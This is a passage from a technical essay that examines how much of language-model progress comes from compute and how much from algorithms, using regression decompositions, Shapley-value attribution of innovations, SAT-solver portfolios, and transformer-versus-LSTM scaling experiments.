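The release period can shift a model's log-odds by only about 0.7. If a third of the models came out in the earliest period, the standard deviation due to release period is 0.33 and the variance is 0.11. Compute therefore explains about five times as much variance as shared progress, although its typical effect is only a little more than twice as large, because variance depends on the square of the effects. This estimate ignores the correlation between compute and release date, but it is consistent with the published shares.

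The middles of the earliest and latest periods are about 1.6 years apart, so shared progress adds roughly 0.43 to the log-odds each year. If methods improved at the same rate but the sample covered ten years, with release dates spread evenly, shared progress would have a variance of about 1.5. That is nearly three times the variance of compute, assuming the spread of compute stayed the same. Shared progress would then appear to be the dominant factor, even though algorithms were improving no faster.

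Mertens and colleagues' samples show a milder version of this effect. Shared progress accounts for a larger share when they split the major developers' models by compute, which they attribute to the narrower range of compute in each half.

### From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5

A variance share says little about how the best models improved, so Mertens and colleagues also divided a single gain. The best model of the earliest period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with an adjusted score of 30.2%. The best of the latest was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. Because the equation adds up its terms in log-odds, each contribution is the same in every order, and the calculation does not need Shapley values. The last column converts each contribution into an equivalent multiple of compute:

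| Source | Change in log-odds | Equivalent multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 | 5,000 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | 7.5 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 | 2.2 |
| Model-specific | −1.3 | 1/50 |
| **Total** | **+2.5** | **about 1,700** |

The rounded contributions add up to 2.6 instead of 2.5. Compute accounts for about 115% of the gain. Shared progress accounts for 28%, but the algorithmic share is about −15% if everything other than compute counts as algorithmic. The difference is due to the model-specific term, which implies that GPT-4.5 performed as if it had used only 2% of its compute, relative to Llama 2 70B's standing among Meta's models.

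A more likely explanation is that the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, 10^27.6 FLOP, is too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. Even 100,000 of them running at peak speed for 165 days would reach only about 10^27.2 FLOP. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, Epoch AI's ranges imply between 10^26.1 and 10^26.8 FLOP.

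If the regression's coefficients stayed the same, those amounts would reduce compute's contribution from 2.9 to between 1.7 and 2.3, or 68–89% of the gain. The model-specific term would shrink to between −0.2 and −0.7. Compute would still be the largest contributor, but its contribution would no longer exceed the total gain.

The figures are still inconsistent when Thompson's estimates are left out. The best model of the latest period is then DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2%. Mertens and colleagues list contributions of +1.5 from compute, +0.7 from shared progress, −0.3 from the developer and −0.7 from the model. These add up to 1.2, but the listed total is 2.5 and the two scores imply a gain of 1.8, so at least one of the entries must be wrong.

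The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, is also doubtful. It is what 6ND gives for all of the model's 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Counting only those gives 10^24.5 FLOP and cuts compute's contribution from 1.5 to about 0.5. Compute's large share therefore depends on how the study counts parameters. The lower figure is not a new estimate for the frontier, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the regression's coefficients.

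The same regression gives the opposite result for small models. Mertens and colleagues compared the first model from a major developer to reach an adjusted score of 15%, Google's Flan UL2, with the smallest later one to do so, Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Training compute fell 50-fold, which lowered the log-odds by 1.4. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.8, so the score rose slightly. The real saving in compute is smaller because Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down and retraining a larger model, and the compute figure covers only the retraining.

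### Shares of a performance level

Mertens and colleagues' best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. *3 Questions* (2026), an announcement from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, describes it the same way. The study's abstract instead refers to 80–90% of "performance differences", but the underlying figures, 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, are shares of each model's level of performance, not of the improvement from one model to the other.

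To calculate a share of a level, one has to decide where the level starts. Log-odds have no natural zero, since a score of 0% corresponds to minus infinity, and neither does the logarithm of compute. Mertens and colleagues do not state their starting point, but their coefficients reproduce both published figures if compute's contribution starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that amount, the regression predicts that a small developer's model from the earliest period would score 0.1%. Other starting points give different shares:

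| Compute counted as zero | Compute's share, Llama 2 70B | Compute's share, GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | 93% | 95% |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 77% | 88% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 62% | 84% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 34% | 78% |

The baseline for algorithms is just as arbitrary. Shared progress starts at zero in the earliest period, so Llama 2 70B receives no credit for any method the field developed before October 2022, including the transformer. An earlier baseline would give algorithms a larger share of both models' performance.

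Neither choice affects the contributions to the change between the two models, because moving a starting point adds or subtracts the same amount for both.

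## Dividing algorithmic progress among individual innovations

A time trend can show that language models needed less compute each year, but not whether the reduction came from the transformer, a better training procedure or many small changes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider experiments better suited to judging particular innovations.

Such an experiment compares systems with and without the innovation. The answer depends on what else those systems contain.

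### Adding, removing and averaging

A researcher can measure an innovation's contribution by adding it to the old system or by removing it from the new one, and the removal is called an ablation. The Shapley value, which averages the innovation's contribution over all the orders in which the innovations could be added, requires more work.

Suppose innovations A and B each give a compute-equivalent gain of 2 on their own but only 2.5 together, perhaps because they fix the same weakness. Innovation C gives a gain of 1.5 in any system. All three together give 2.5 × 1.5, or 3.75.

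| | A | B | C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added alone to the old system | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Removed alone from the new system | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Shapley value | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.5 | 3.75 |

A, B and C together give a gain of 3.75, and removing A leaves a gain of 3, so A appears to contribute a factor of only 3.75/3, or 1.25. The Shapley value instead averages A's contribution over all the orders in which the three innovations could be added. A contributes a factor of 2 in the half of the orders where it comes before B, and 1.25 in the half where it comes after. The average of ln 2 and ln 1.25 is 0.458, which corresponds to a factor of 1.58. Only the Shapley values multiply to the true total of 3.75.

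The logarithms are necessary because compute savings multiply, while Shapley values add up. Without logarithms, the calculation would divide the rise from 1 to 3.75 into three equal parts, even though C saves less compute than A or B.

Innovations can also reinforce each other. Suppose D and E each save nothing alone but together halve the compute needed. The gains from adding each one alone multiply to 1, and the losses from removing each one from the pair multiply to 4, while the joint gain is 2. With two innovations, a product of removal losses above the joint gain is therefore a sign that they reinforce each other, and a product below it is a sign that they overlap.

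The Shapley value is difficult to use with many innovations because it requires 2ⁿ coalition values for n innovations, or 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. The data and recipe experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* avoided this problem by treating each year's recipe as a single factor, so it cannot show how much of the 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes came from optimisers, positional encodings or normalisation.

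Sampling the orders requires training far fewer systems. The researcher shuffles the list of innovations, adds them to the old system in that order, and trains a model after each addition. After several shuffles, the researcher averages the logarithms of each innovation's gains. The gains in each shuffle multiply to the full gain, so the averaged gains do too. For twenty innovations, fifty shuffles require training at most 952 systems.

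The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of shuffles. In the example, 25 shuffles would estimate A's gain with a standard error of about 5%. Also running each shuffle in reverse can reduce the error, because A then comes before B in exactly one of the two orders. If innovations interact only in pairs, one shuffle and its reverse give the exact Shapley values, apart from training noise.

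### Removing components from a modern transformer

Gundlach and colleagues tested components of a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters by changing one component at a time. They tried several learning rates for each version and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
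|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary positional encoding | Sinusoidal positional encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler normalisation) | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | below 1.05 |

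Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, and positional encoding marks where each token is in the text. An activation function is the non-linear step in each layer, and an optimiser is the rule for adjusting the parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues then built a "Retro" transformer with older versions of the normalisation, positional encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. The gains from the individual changes multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, whereas multiplying the individual gains by the gain from the LSTM to the Retro transformer gives a prediction of 21.7.

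The LSTM comparison adds little independent evidence about interactions. The step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer is a factor of about 6 whether calculated as 21.7/3.55 or 7.9/1.33, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the same four components.

Most of the single gains were measured by removing an innovation, so the result is the opposite of the example with A and B, where the gains measured by removal multiply to less than the joint gain. It looks more like the example with D and E. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. A modern transformer's components may similarly suit each other, so that reverting one hurts performance by more than its share of the original improvement.

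They describe the gains as "sub-multiplicative", but adding the same components to an old transformer would not necessarily bring diminishing returns. If the components reinforce each other, the gains from adding each one alone could multiply to less than the gain from adding them all. With four components this is only a possibility, because the removals do not determine the results for every smaller combination.

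Much of the discrepancy also comes from how the gains were measured. The single gains came from training models of one size, while the joint gains came from curves fitted across many sizes. Gundlach and colleagues report in a footnote that individual training runs give a joint gain of 2.7 instead of 1.33 for the four components, and 5.9 instead of 7.9 for the whole change from the LSTM. With this more comparable measurement, multiplying the four single gains overstates their joint gain by about 30%, instead of nearly 170%.

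### Rescaling the single gains

To make their breakdown of progress consistent with the joint result, Gundlach and colleagues shrink the single gains in proportion to their logarithms. If the single gains m₁, m₂ and so on multiply to P, and the measured joint gain is J, each adjusted gain is

mᵢ′ = mᵢ^(ln J/ln P)

For the four components, the exponent is ln 1.33/ln 3.55, or 0.225. Raising each gain to this power reduces the gain from rotary encoding from 1.44 to 1.09 and the gain from moving the normalisation from 1.87 to 1.15. With the joint gain of 2.7 from individual training runs, the exponent would be 0.78 and the gain from rotary encoding would be 1.33.

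Like Shapley values, the adjusted gains multiply to the right total, but the rule spreads the interaction over every innovation, including those that do not interact. In the earlier example, rescaling the additions gives 1.67 each for A and B and 1.35 for C, while rescaling the removals gives 1.41 each for A and B and 1.88 for C. Both results for C are wrong because C saves the same proportion of compute in every system. The Shapley value leaves C at 1.5 and divides the overlap between A and B.

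Rescaling is attractive because it requires only the single-component results and one joint result. But the full Shapley calculation for four components requires only 16 systems, and Gundlach and colleagues had already trained close equivalents of six. Their final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, so training the remaining combinations would probably have been feasible at this size.

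### Adding components to an older model

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added innovations to a simplified GPT-2 and trained each version for 50,000 steps. They calculated the gain by comparing how many steps the original and modified models needed to reach the original's final loss.

| Innovation | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
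|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positional encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Product of the three | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| All three together, measured | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multiplying the gains from the additions overstates the joint gain by only 5–7%, so these innovations seem nearly independent. A full Shapley calculation would need results for the three missing pairs, but it would probably change little. If the innovations interact only in pairs and no two reinforce each other, each Shapley value is at most about 3% below the gain in the table.

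FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation so that the processor spends less time moving data. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, but its compute-equivalent gain was 1.00 because the gain is measured in operations rather than hours. Measuring progress in compute multipliers therefore assigns no share to FlashAttention, even though many developers use it to train faster.

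Sanderson and colleagues also used published results to estimate gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. They estimated gains of about 1.7 each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation.

Multiplying these estimates would not give a reliable total, because each starts from a different system. The figure for layer normalisation comes from an LSTM that needed 60% as many training steps with it, and the figure for rotary encoding from a model that matched BERT with 65 million parameters instead of 110 million. The upper estimate for mixture-of-experts compares the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways. Sanderson and colleagues consider their lower estimate of 7 more reliable. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed other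 comparisons and chose a gain of at most 2, so the choice of source matters more here than the interactions in either experiment.

### A regression term for the transformer

Ho and colleagues also tried to isolate the transformer's effect using observational data. They added a term to their language-model regression that multiplies every transformer's predicted loss by the same factor. Using data on 103 transformers and 127 other models, they estimated that a transformer has a 4.6% lower loss (95% interval 3.0% to 7.0%) than a non-transformer of the same size, training data and release date.

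They converted this into compute by calculating how much smaller a transformer and its dataset could be while matching the other model. The median compute-equivalent gain is 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, and 6.6 at 10²² FLOP.

A 4.6% reduction in loss is equivalent to so much compute because the fitted loss falls slowly with scale. With the regression's exponents of 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data, loss under an optimal division of compute is proportional to C^(−0.025). Reducing it by 4.6% without the transformer therefore takes about 6.5 times as much compute. With the exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the same reduction would take only about 1.4 times as much. The gain therefore depends strongly on the exponents, although refitting the regression with the larger ones might also change the 4.6% estimate.

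On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 7.2 is about 20% of the estimated algorithmic progress over nine years, or nearly two years' worth. The interval ranges from 12% to 38% of that progress. Ho and colleagues also tried to estimate progress after excluding all transformers from the sample, but the remaining half of the data was too little to give a useful result.

Unlike an ablation, this estimate could have a selection bias like the one Whitfill described, because the laboratories that adopted transformers may also have had better data or training methods. Ho and colleagues also did not control for the length of text each model could use, and longer texts might favour transformers.

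The estimated saving also depends on which older model the transformer is compared with. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving for translation by comparing a 2017 transformer with a 2014 model, so their figure includes three years of other improvements. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a saving of at least 20-fold by comparing the transformer with the best earlier system for translating English into French, which used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP against the transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸. Both figures are above the regression's median, but they come from a different task.

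### Sharing credit among SAT solvers

A full Shapley calculation is much easier for SAT solvers. Different solvers are good at different problems, so users can run several as a portfolio and keep the best result for each problem. Once researchers have run every solver on every problem, they can calculate the performance of any portfolio without further experiments.

*Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, by Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, measures a portfolio mainly by how many problems at least one of its solvers solves, with running time as a tie-breaker. A solver's standalone score is its contribution when it joins the portfolio first, and its marginal contribution is what it adds when it joins last. The Shapley value averages the solver's contribution over all possible joining orders.

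With this measure, Shapley values can be computed without evaluating all 2ⁿ portfolios. Ignoring running time, if k solvers can solve a problem, each gets 1/k of the credit, because each is equally likely to come first among the k in a random ordering. Suppose solver 1 solves problems x₁ and x₂, solver 2 solves only x₁, solver 3 solves only x₂, and solver 4 solves only x₃. Their Shapley values are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Solvers 1, 2 and 3 each have a marginal contribution of zero, although removing all three would leave two of the three problems unsolved.

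The SAT competitions contained similar cases. In the 2014 track for hand-crafted problems, two versions of the solver Riss performed identically, so neither contributed anything when added last, but each had a Shapley value of 6.9. SparrowToRiss had the highest Shapley value in that track, although it solved no problem that no other solver could solve. In the 2013 track for practical applications, minipure ranked third from last by standalone score but second by Shapley value.

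The 1/k shortcut does not apply to innovations inside a language model. A portfolio can keep the better of two solvers' answers, so adding a solver never makes the portfolio worse, and no solver depends on another. Components of a neural network can conflict with or depend on each other, and researchers have to train each combination to measure these interactions.

### Respecting the order of invention

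The ordinary Shapley value also treats old and new solvers as if they had appeared together. If a new solver handles every problem that an older one could solve, the two share the credit for those problems equally. *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* (Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues, 2018) considers this unfair to the older solver, which advanced the field when it appeared. Its temporal Shapley value averages only over orders in which every solver from an earlier period joins before any solver from a later one. Solvers from the same period can join in any order.

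In the example with four solvers, suppose solvers 2 and 3 appeared in 2015, solver 1 in 2016 and solver 4 in 2017. Solver 1 now receives nothing, because solvers 2 and 3 had already solved both of its problems, and solvers 2, 3 and 4 receive 1 each. Kotthoff and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that satisfies versions of the Shapley axioms adapted to dates. For example, equal treatment applies only to algorithms from the same period.

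The same rule could divide compute-equivalent gains. If A appeared a year before B, A would receive its full gain of 2 and B only 1.25. If they appeared in the same year, each would receive 1.58, so the result depends on how finely the analyst divides time. The rule favours the earlier innovation when two overlap, but the later one when they reinforce each other. For example, if D came before E, E would receive all of their joint gain, although E would be useless without D.

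In AI, the temporal value needs fewer artificial systems. For ten innovations from ten different years, it needs only 11 systems instead of 1,024, and each combines innovations that were all available at the time. It also avoids some impossible combinations. For example, rotary encoding modifies the attention mechanism, so it can't be added to a plain LSTM, which has no attention.

### Results for sorting, SAT and constraint solvers

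Kotthoff and colleagues first compared versions of quicksort, which sorts a list by repeatedly dividing it around a chosen element, the pivot. They included insertion sort as an older method and tested lists of 10,000 to 500,000 elements. The newest version, which uses two pivots and dates from 2009, ranked first by both standalone performance and the ordinary Shapley value. By the temporal value, quicksort with a random pivot, which they date to 1961, contributed the most. The two-pivot version ranked in the middle, behind the original versions but ahead of the smaller refinements made in between.

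For SAT, they ran solvers from five competitions between 2007 and 2014. On 1,203 randomly generated problems, the changes in rank were large:

| Solver | Year | Ordinary Shapley value (rank) | Temporal Shapley value (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gnovelty+ | 2007 | 20.5 (18th) | 144.3 (1st) |
| March-KS | 2007 | 14.2 (27th) | 44.4 (7th) |
| dimetheus | 2014 | 78.4 (1st) | 35.1 (9th) |

Dimetheus was the strongest solver, but earlier solvers could already handle many of the problems it solved.

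Kotthoff and colleagues also added up the temporal values for each competition and concluded that progress had slowed. Their values for individual solvers give these totals:

| Competition | Problems credited to its solvers |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 590 |
| 2009 | 125 |
| 2011 | 101 |
| 2013 | 10 |
| 2014 | 110 |

These totals do not clearly support a slowdown. The calculation starts with no solvers, so the 2007 total includes every problem that the 2007 solvers could solve, even if older solvers could have solved it too. After 2007, the totals fell until 2013, but the 2014 solvers added 110 problems in one year, almost as many as the 2009 solvers had added in two years. Fewer unsolved problems were also left by 2014.

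The third test used constraint solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of rules, such as a timetable without clashes. Kotthoff and colleagues took solvers from the MiniZinc challenges of 2014 to 2016 and scored them by running time. In the main track they report, switching from the ordinary to the temporal Shapley value moved ORTools from 2014 up from sixth place to first and LCG-Glucose from 2016 down from first to 13th. The yearly totals fell in this track too, but the 2014 total again measures everything the earliest solvers could do, so only the 2015 and 2016 totals measure improvement. In the parallel-solver track, the improvement was slightly larger in 2016 than in 2015.

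## Algorithms whose benefit grows with compute

An innovation's contribution can also depend on the amount of compute used. A method that halves the compute needed for a small training run might cut it by nine tenths for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues express the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), which has a simple form when the old and new methods follow scaling laws with different exponents.

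### When the new method has a steeper scaling law

Reducible loss is the part of a model's loss that lies above the irreducible loss. Suppose it equals A C^(−a) with the old method and A′ C^(−a′) with the new one, where a′ is larger than a. The new method matches the old one with C/f(C) of compute, so

A C^(−a) = A′ (C/f)^(−a′)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (A/A′)^(1/a′) × C^(1 − a/a′)

The gain is therefore a power of compute. If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and f is constant, so a single multiplier describes it. If a′ is larger, the gain grows with compute.

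In this formula, C is the compute that the old method uses. Analysts more often know the compute K of the new model and ask how much the old method would need to match it. The gain is then

(A/A′)^(1/a) × K^(a′/a − 1)

Both formulas describe the same two curves, but they compare them at different levels of loss.

The gain is 1 at the amount of compute where the curves cross. With less compute, the new method is worse than the old one, so a laboratory that tests ideas only in small runs could reject a method that would have been valuable at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could hold back the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

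### One example in all three methods

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 17% (0.08 orders of magnitude) with the old method and by 21% (0.10 orders of magnitude) with the new one. Both methods start with the same loss, and compute then grows a millionfold.

| | Starting compute | A million times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Old method, total cut in loss | 0 | 0.48 |
| New method, total cut in loss | 0 | 0.60 |

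The compute-equivalent gain is 1 at the start, but at the end it depends on which method's final performance is the reference. The new method needs 10^4.8 times the starting compute to match the old method's final cut of 0.48, so the gain is 10^1.2, or about 16. The old method would need 10^7.5 times the starting compute to match the new method's final cut of 0.60, so the gain is 10^1.5, or about 32.

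The Shapley value averages the contribution of algorithms over the two orders in which the developer could make the changes. If the developer changes the algorithm first, the new algorithm adds nothing, so algorithms get 0% of the improvement. If the developer buys the compute first, the new algorithm adds 0.12 of the total 0.60 fall in log loss, or 20%. The average is 10%. Algorithms contribute only through their interaction with compute, and the Shapley value splits that interaction equally between the two. If the analyst measures the fall in the loss instead of the fall in its logarithm, the Shapley share of algorithms is 5%.

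The 32-fold gain also implies an algorithmic share of 20%, because it accounts for 1.5 of the 7.5 orders of magnitude by which effective compute grew. The ordering that adds algorithms last gives the same share, since both calculations compare the methods after compute has grown. Measuring a compute equivalent at the largest scale therefore attributes the entire interaction to algorithms.

A regression without an interaction term has one slope b for compute and one fixed bonus c for the new method. Fitting it to all four results gives b = 0.09 and c = 0.06. The implied gain is 10^(0.06/0.09), or 4.6, at every scale, which is too high at the start and too low at the end. The algorithmic share is 10%, the same as the Shapley value.

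If developers have trained only the old method with little compute and the new method with a lot, the regression can determine only the sum 6b + c = 0.60, as when compute grows in step with time. Estimating b from other models that use the old method gives 0.08 and a 32-fold gain at every scale, while estimating it from models that use the new method gives 0.10, which makes c zero, so algorithms seem not to have improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the slope within families of models, which avoids selection bias but does not resolve this ambiguity.

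### Scaling runs with LSTMs and transformers

To find out whether real innovations behave like this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. All the models trained on the same web text with the same tokenizer. Each trained on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual recommendation, so that training did not stop too early. For each architecture, the researchers tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and used the results to set the learning rate for the full runs.

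They then took the lowest loss at each amount of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law:

| Model | Scaling exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| "Retro" transformer with older components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, close to the 61-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found for translation.

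The other changes they tested hardly affected the slope. The Retro and modern transformers have similar exponents, and so do transformers trained with AdamW and with the older stochastic gradient descent. A single multiplier may therefore be adequate for many small improvements, even if it fails for the transformer itself. Earlier studies disagreed on whether architecture affects the exponent. Several found little effect, but Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also scale better than LSTMs when modelling speech.

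Extending the fitted curves shows how quickly the gap in compute would grow if the exponents stayed the same:

| Compute (FLOP) | LSTM loss | Modern transformer loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.70 | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 3.73 | 90 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.71 | 3.09 | 540 |
| 10²² | 3.23 | 2.68 | 3,200 |

The transformer's advantage in loss stays close to 0.6 throughout. The gain in compute rises because the LSTM's curve flattens, so making up the same difference in loss takes more and more compute. At lower compute, the curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better model.

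### Dividing compute between parameters and data

A change in how developers allocate compute can also bring a benefit that grows with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most additional compute to train larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, which became known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to demonstrate it. Later studies traced the error in Kaplan's recommendation partly to the small size of his team's models and the omission of some parameters from the count.

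Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law is correct, used it to predict the loss of a model built to Kaplan's recommendation, and worked out how little compute could have produced the same loss. The gain is

M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.248 + 20.3/C^0.0756)^6.51

The two terms inside the brackets are the reducible losses from limited parameters and limited data. The formula gives these values:

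| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from better allocation |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 46 |

The gain first shrinks as compute approaches about 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the two recommendations nearly coincide. It then grows roughly with the square root of compute, as models built to Kaplan's recommendation fall further below the amount of training data they need.

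The largest values are hypothetical. The formula gives a gain of about 26 for PaLM, which Google trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure assumes 0.08 tokens per parameter, as Kaplan's recommendation would have given, but PaLM actually had 1.44. With PaLM's actual parameters and data, the same scaling law implies a gain of about 3.6, close to the 4 that Ho and colleagues estimated for models of that size (they estimated 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2). Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge they do not know which recommendation most developers followed.

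### The extrapolation to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate total progress since the LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level that the trend for notable models reached in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's allocation | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
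| Changes assumed to save a constant proportion | 2.6 | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,360** | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The figure for the last group includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, taken from published comparisons. It is based on the joint result of the ablations rather than the product of the individual gains.

With 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period may be only about 20-fold. A developer with a small budget would then have benefited far less from a decade of research than one with a large budget. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that much of the progress that regressions attribute to time came from growth in compute. The compute used to train notable models rose about 4.1-fold a year, and each rise increased the transformer's advantage even without new algorithms.

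The total from Gundlach and colleagues is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. The smaller total excludes better tokenizers and better data because the estimates for them were too uncertain. These might contribute factors of up to 1.7 and 3, which together would close most of the gap. This agreement only weakly supports either total, because both are highly uncertain extrapolations.

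### Measuring progress from different reference models

If each innovation saved a fixed proportion of compute at every scale, an analyst could measure progress from any older model and find the same growth rate, because changing the starting model would multiply every gain by the same number. With scale-dependent innovations, the measured growth rate depends on the starting model.

Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more and more compute. The model's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its gain over a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays at 2. The published exponents give similar growth over the LSTM, at 59% a year with the Retro transformer's curve and 73% with the modern transformer's.

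The growth rate is exactly zero because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models save the same proportion of compute at every scale. They did not test this assumption, and they note that newer ways of choosing the number of experts might bring larger benefits at larger scales. Whether or not the assumption holds, a high rate of progress since 2012 shows how poorly the methods of 2012 would perform with today's compute, which does not mean that today's methods are improving at the same rate.

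### Objections to the extrapolation

The scaling runs were very small. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the estimate for 2023 applies to a budget more than 60,000 times larger. Even the 29-fold gap probably involves some extrapolation, because the fitted curve implies that an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the lower loss, and the largest LSTM trained used about 10¹⁷.

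Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficients fixed instead, which also changes the losses within the measured range, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain, so the conclusion about their share is more robust than the estimate of the total.

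The small difference between the Retro and modern transformers also affects the total. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant, which gives a total of about 1,700 before they add mixture-of-experts models. Extending the modern transformer's own curve to the same compute gives about 3,600. Doubling this for mixture-of-experts models gives 7,200, close to the 6,930-fold total in the abstract of their conference version. The total therefore roughly halved between versions, while the share from scale-dependent changes stayed near 90%.

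The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and few have studied how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a more thorough search for good settings at every size could narrow the gap or change the LSTM's slope. As a precedent, they mention that researchers long considered stochastic gradient descent much worse than Adam for transformers, until a recent study found settings that nearly closed that gap.

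They checked some of the obvious alternatives. A two-layer LSTM performed worse than their single-layer version at every scale and had a lower exponent. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But each training update traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use up to 128. On the other hand, 128 tokens is very short, and transformers might have a larger advantage on longer texts.

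The transformer's exponent of 0.093 is better established. A separate study using the same tokenizer and similar data found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.154 using a different tokenizer and different data. That differs from 0.093 by much more than the LSTM's exponent does, so comparing architectures is informative only if the data and tokenizer stay the same, as they did here.

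### Could a regression have found the interaction?

Ho and colleagues considered this possibility when they chose the equation for their language-model regression. Three of their specifications let the exponents vary. In the first version of the paper, these were the lowest prediction errors:

| Specification | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Model 7: same exponents throughout, with a time trend | 0.0486 |
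| Model 13: separate exponents for transformers, with a time trend | 0.0501 |
| Model 14: exponents change over time, with no other progress | 0.0630 |
| Model 15: exponents change over time, with a time trend | 0.0486 |
| Model 16: no algorithmic progress | 0.0631 |

Ho and colleagues concluded that changes in the exponents contributed very little. Model 14 predicts no better than an equation with no progress term, and in model 15 most of the progress comes from the ordinary time trend. These results are evidence against the idea that algorithms improved only through steadily rising exponents. They are much weaker evidence against a smaller or more sudden change in the exponents, because models 13 and 15 fit almost as well as model 7.

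The estimated changes in the exponents are also hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues multiply a rate, usually between 0.001 and 0.01, by the logarithm of "the year". If "the year" means years since 2012, a rate of 0.01 would add 0.024 to an exponent between 2013 and 2023, which is large compared with their data exponent of 0.040. If it means the calendar year, the same rate would add only 0.00005, because the logarithm hardly changes, and a noticeable change would require a rate hundreds of times larger.

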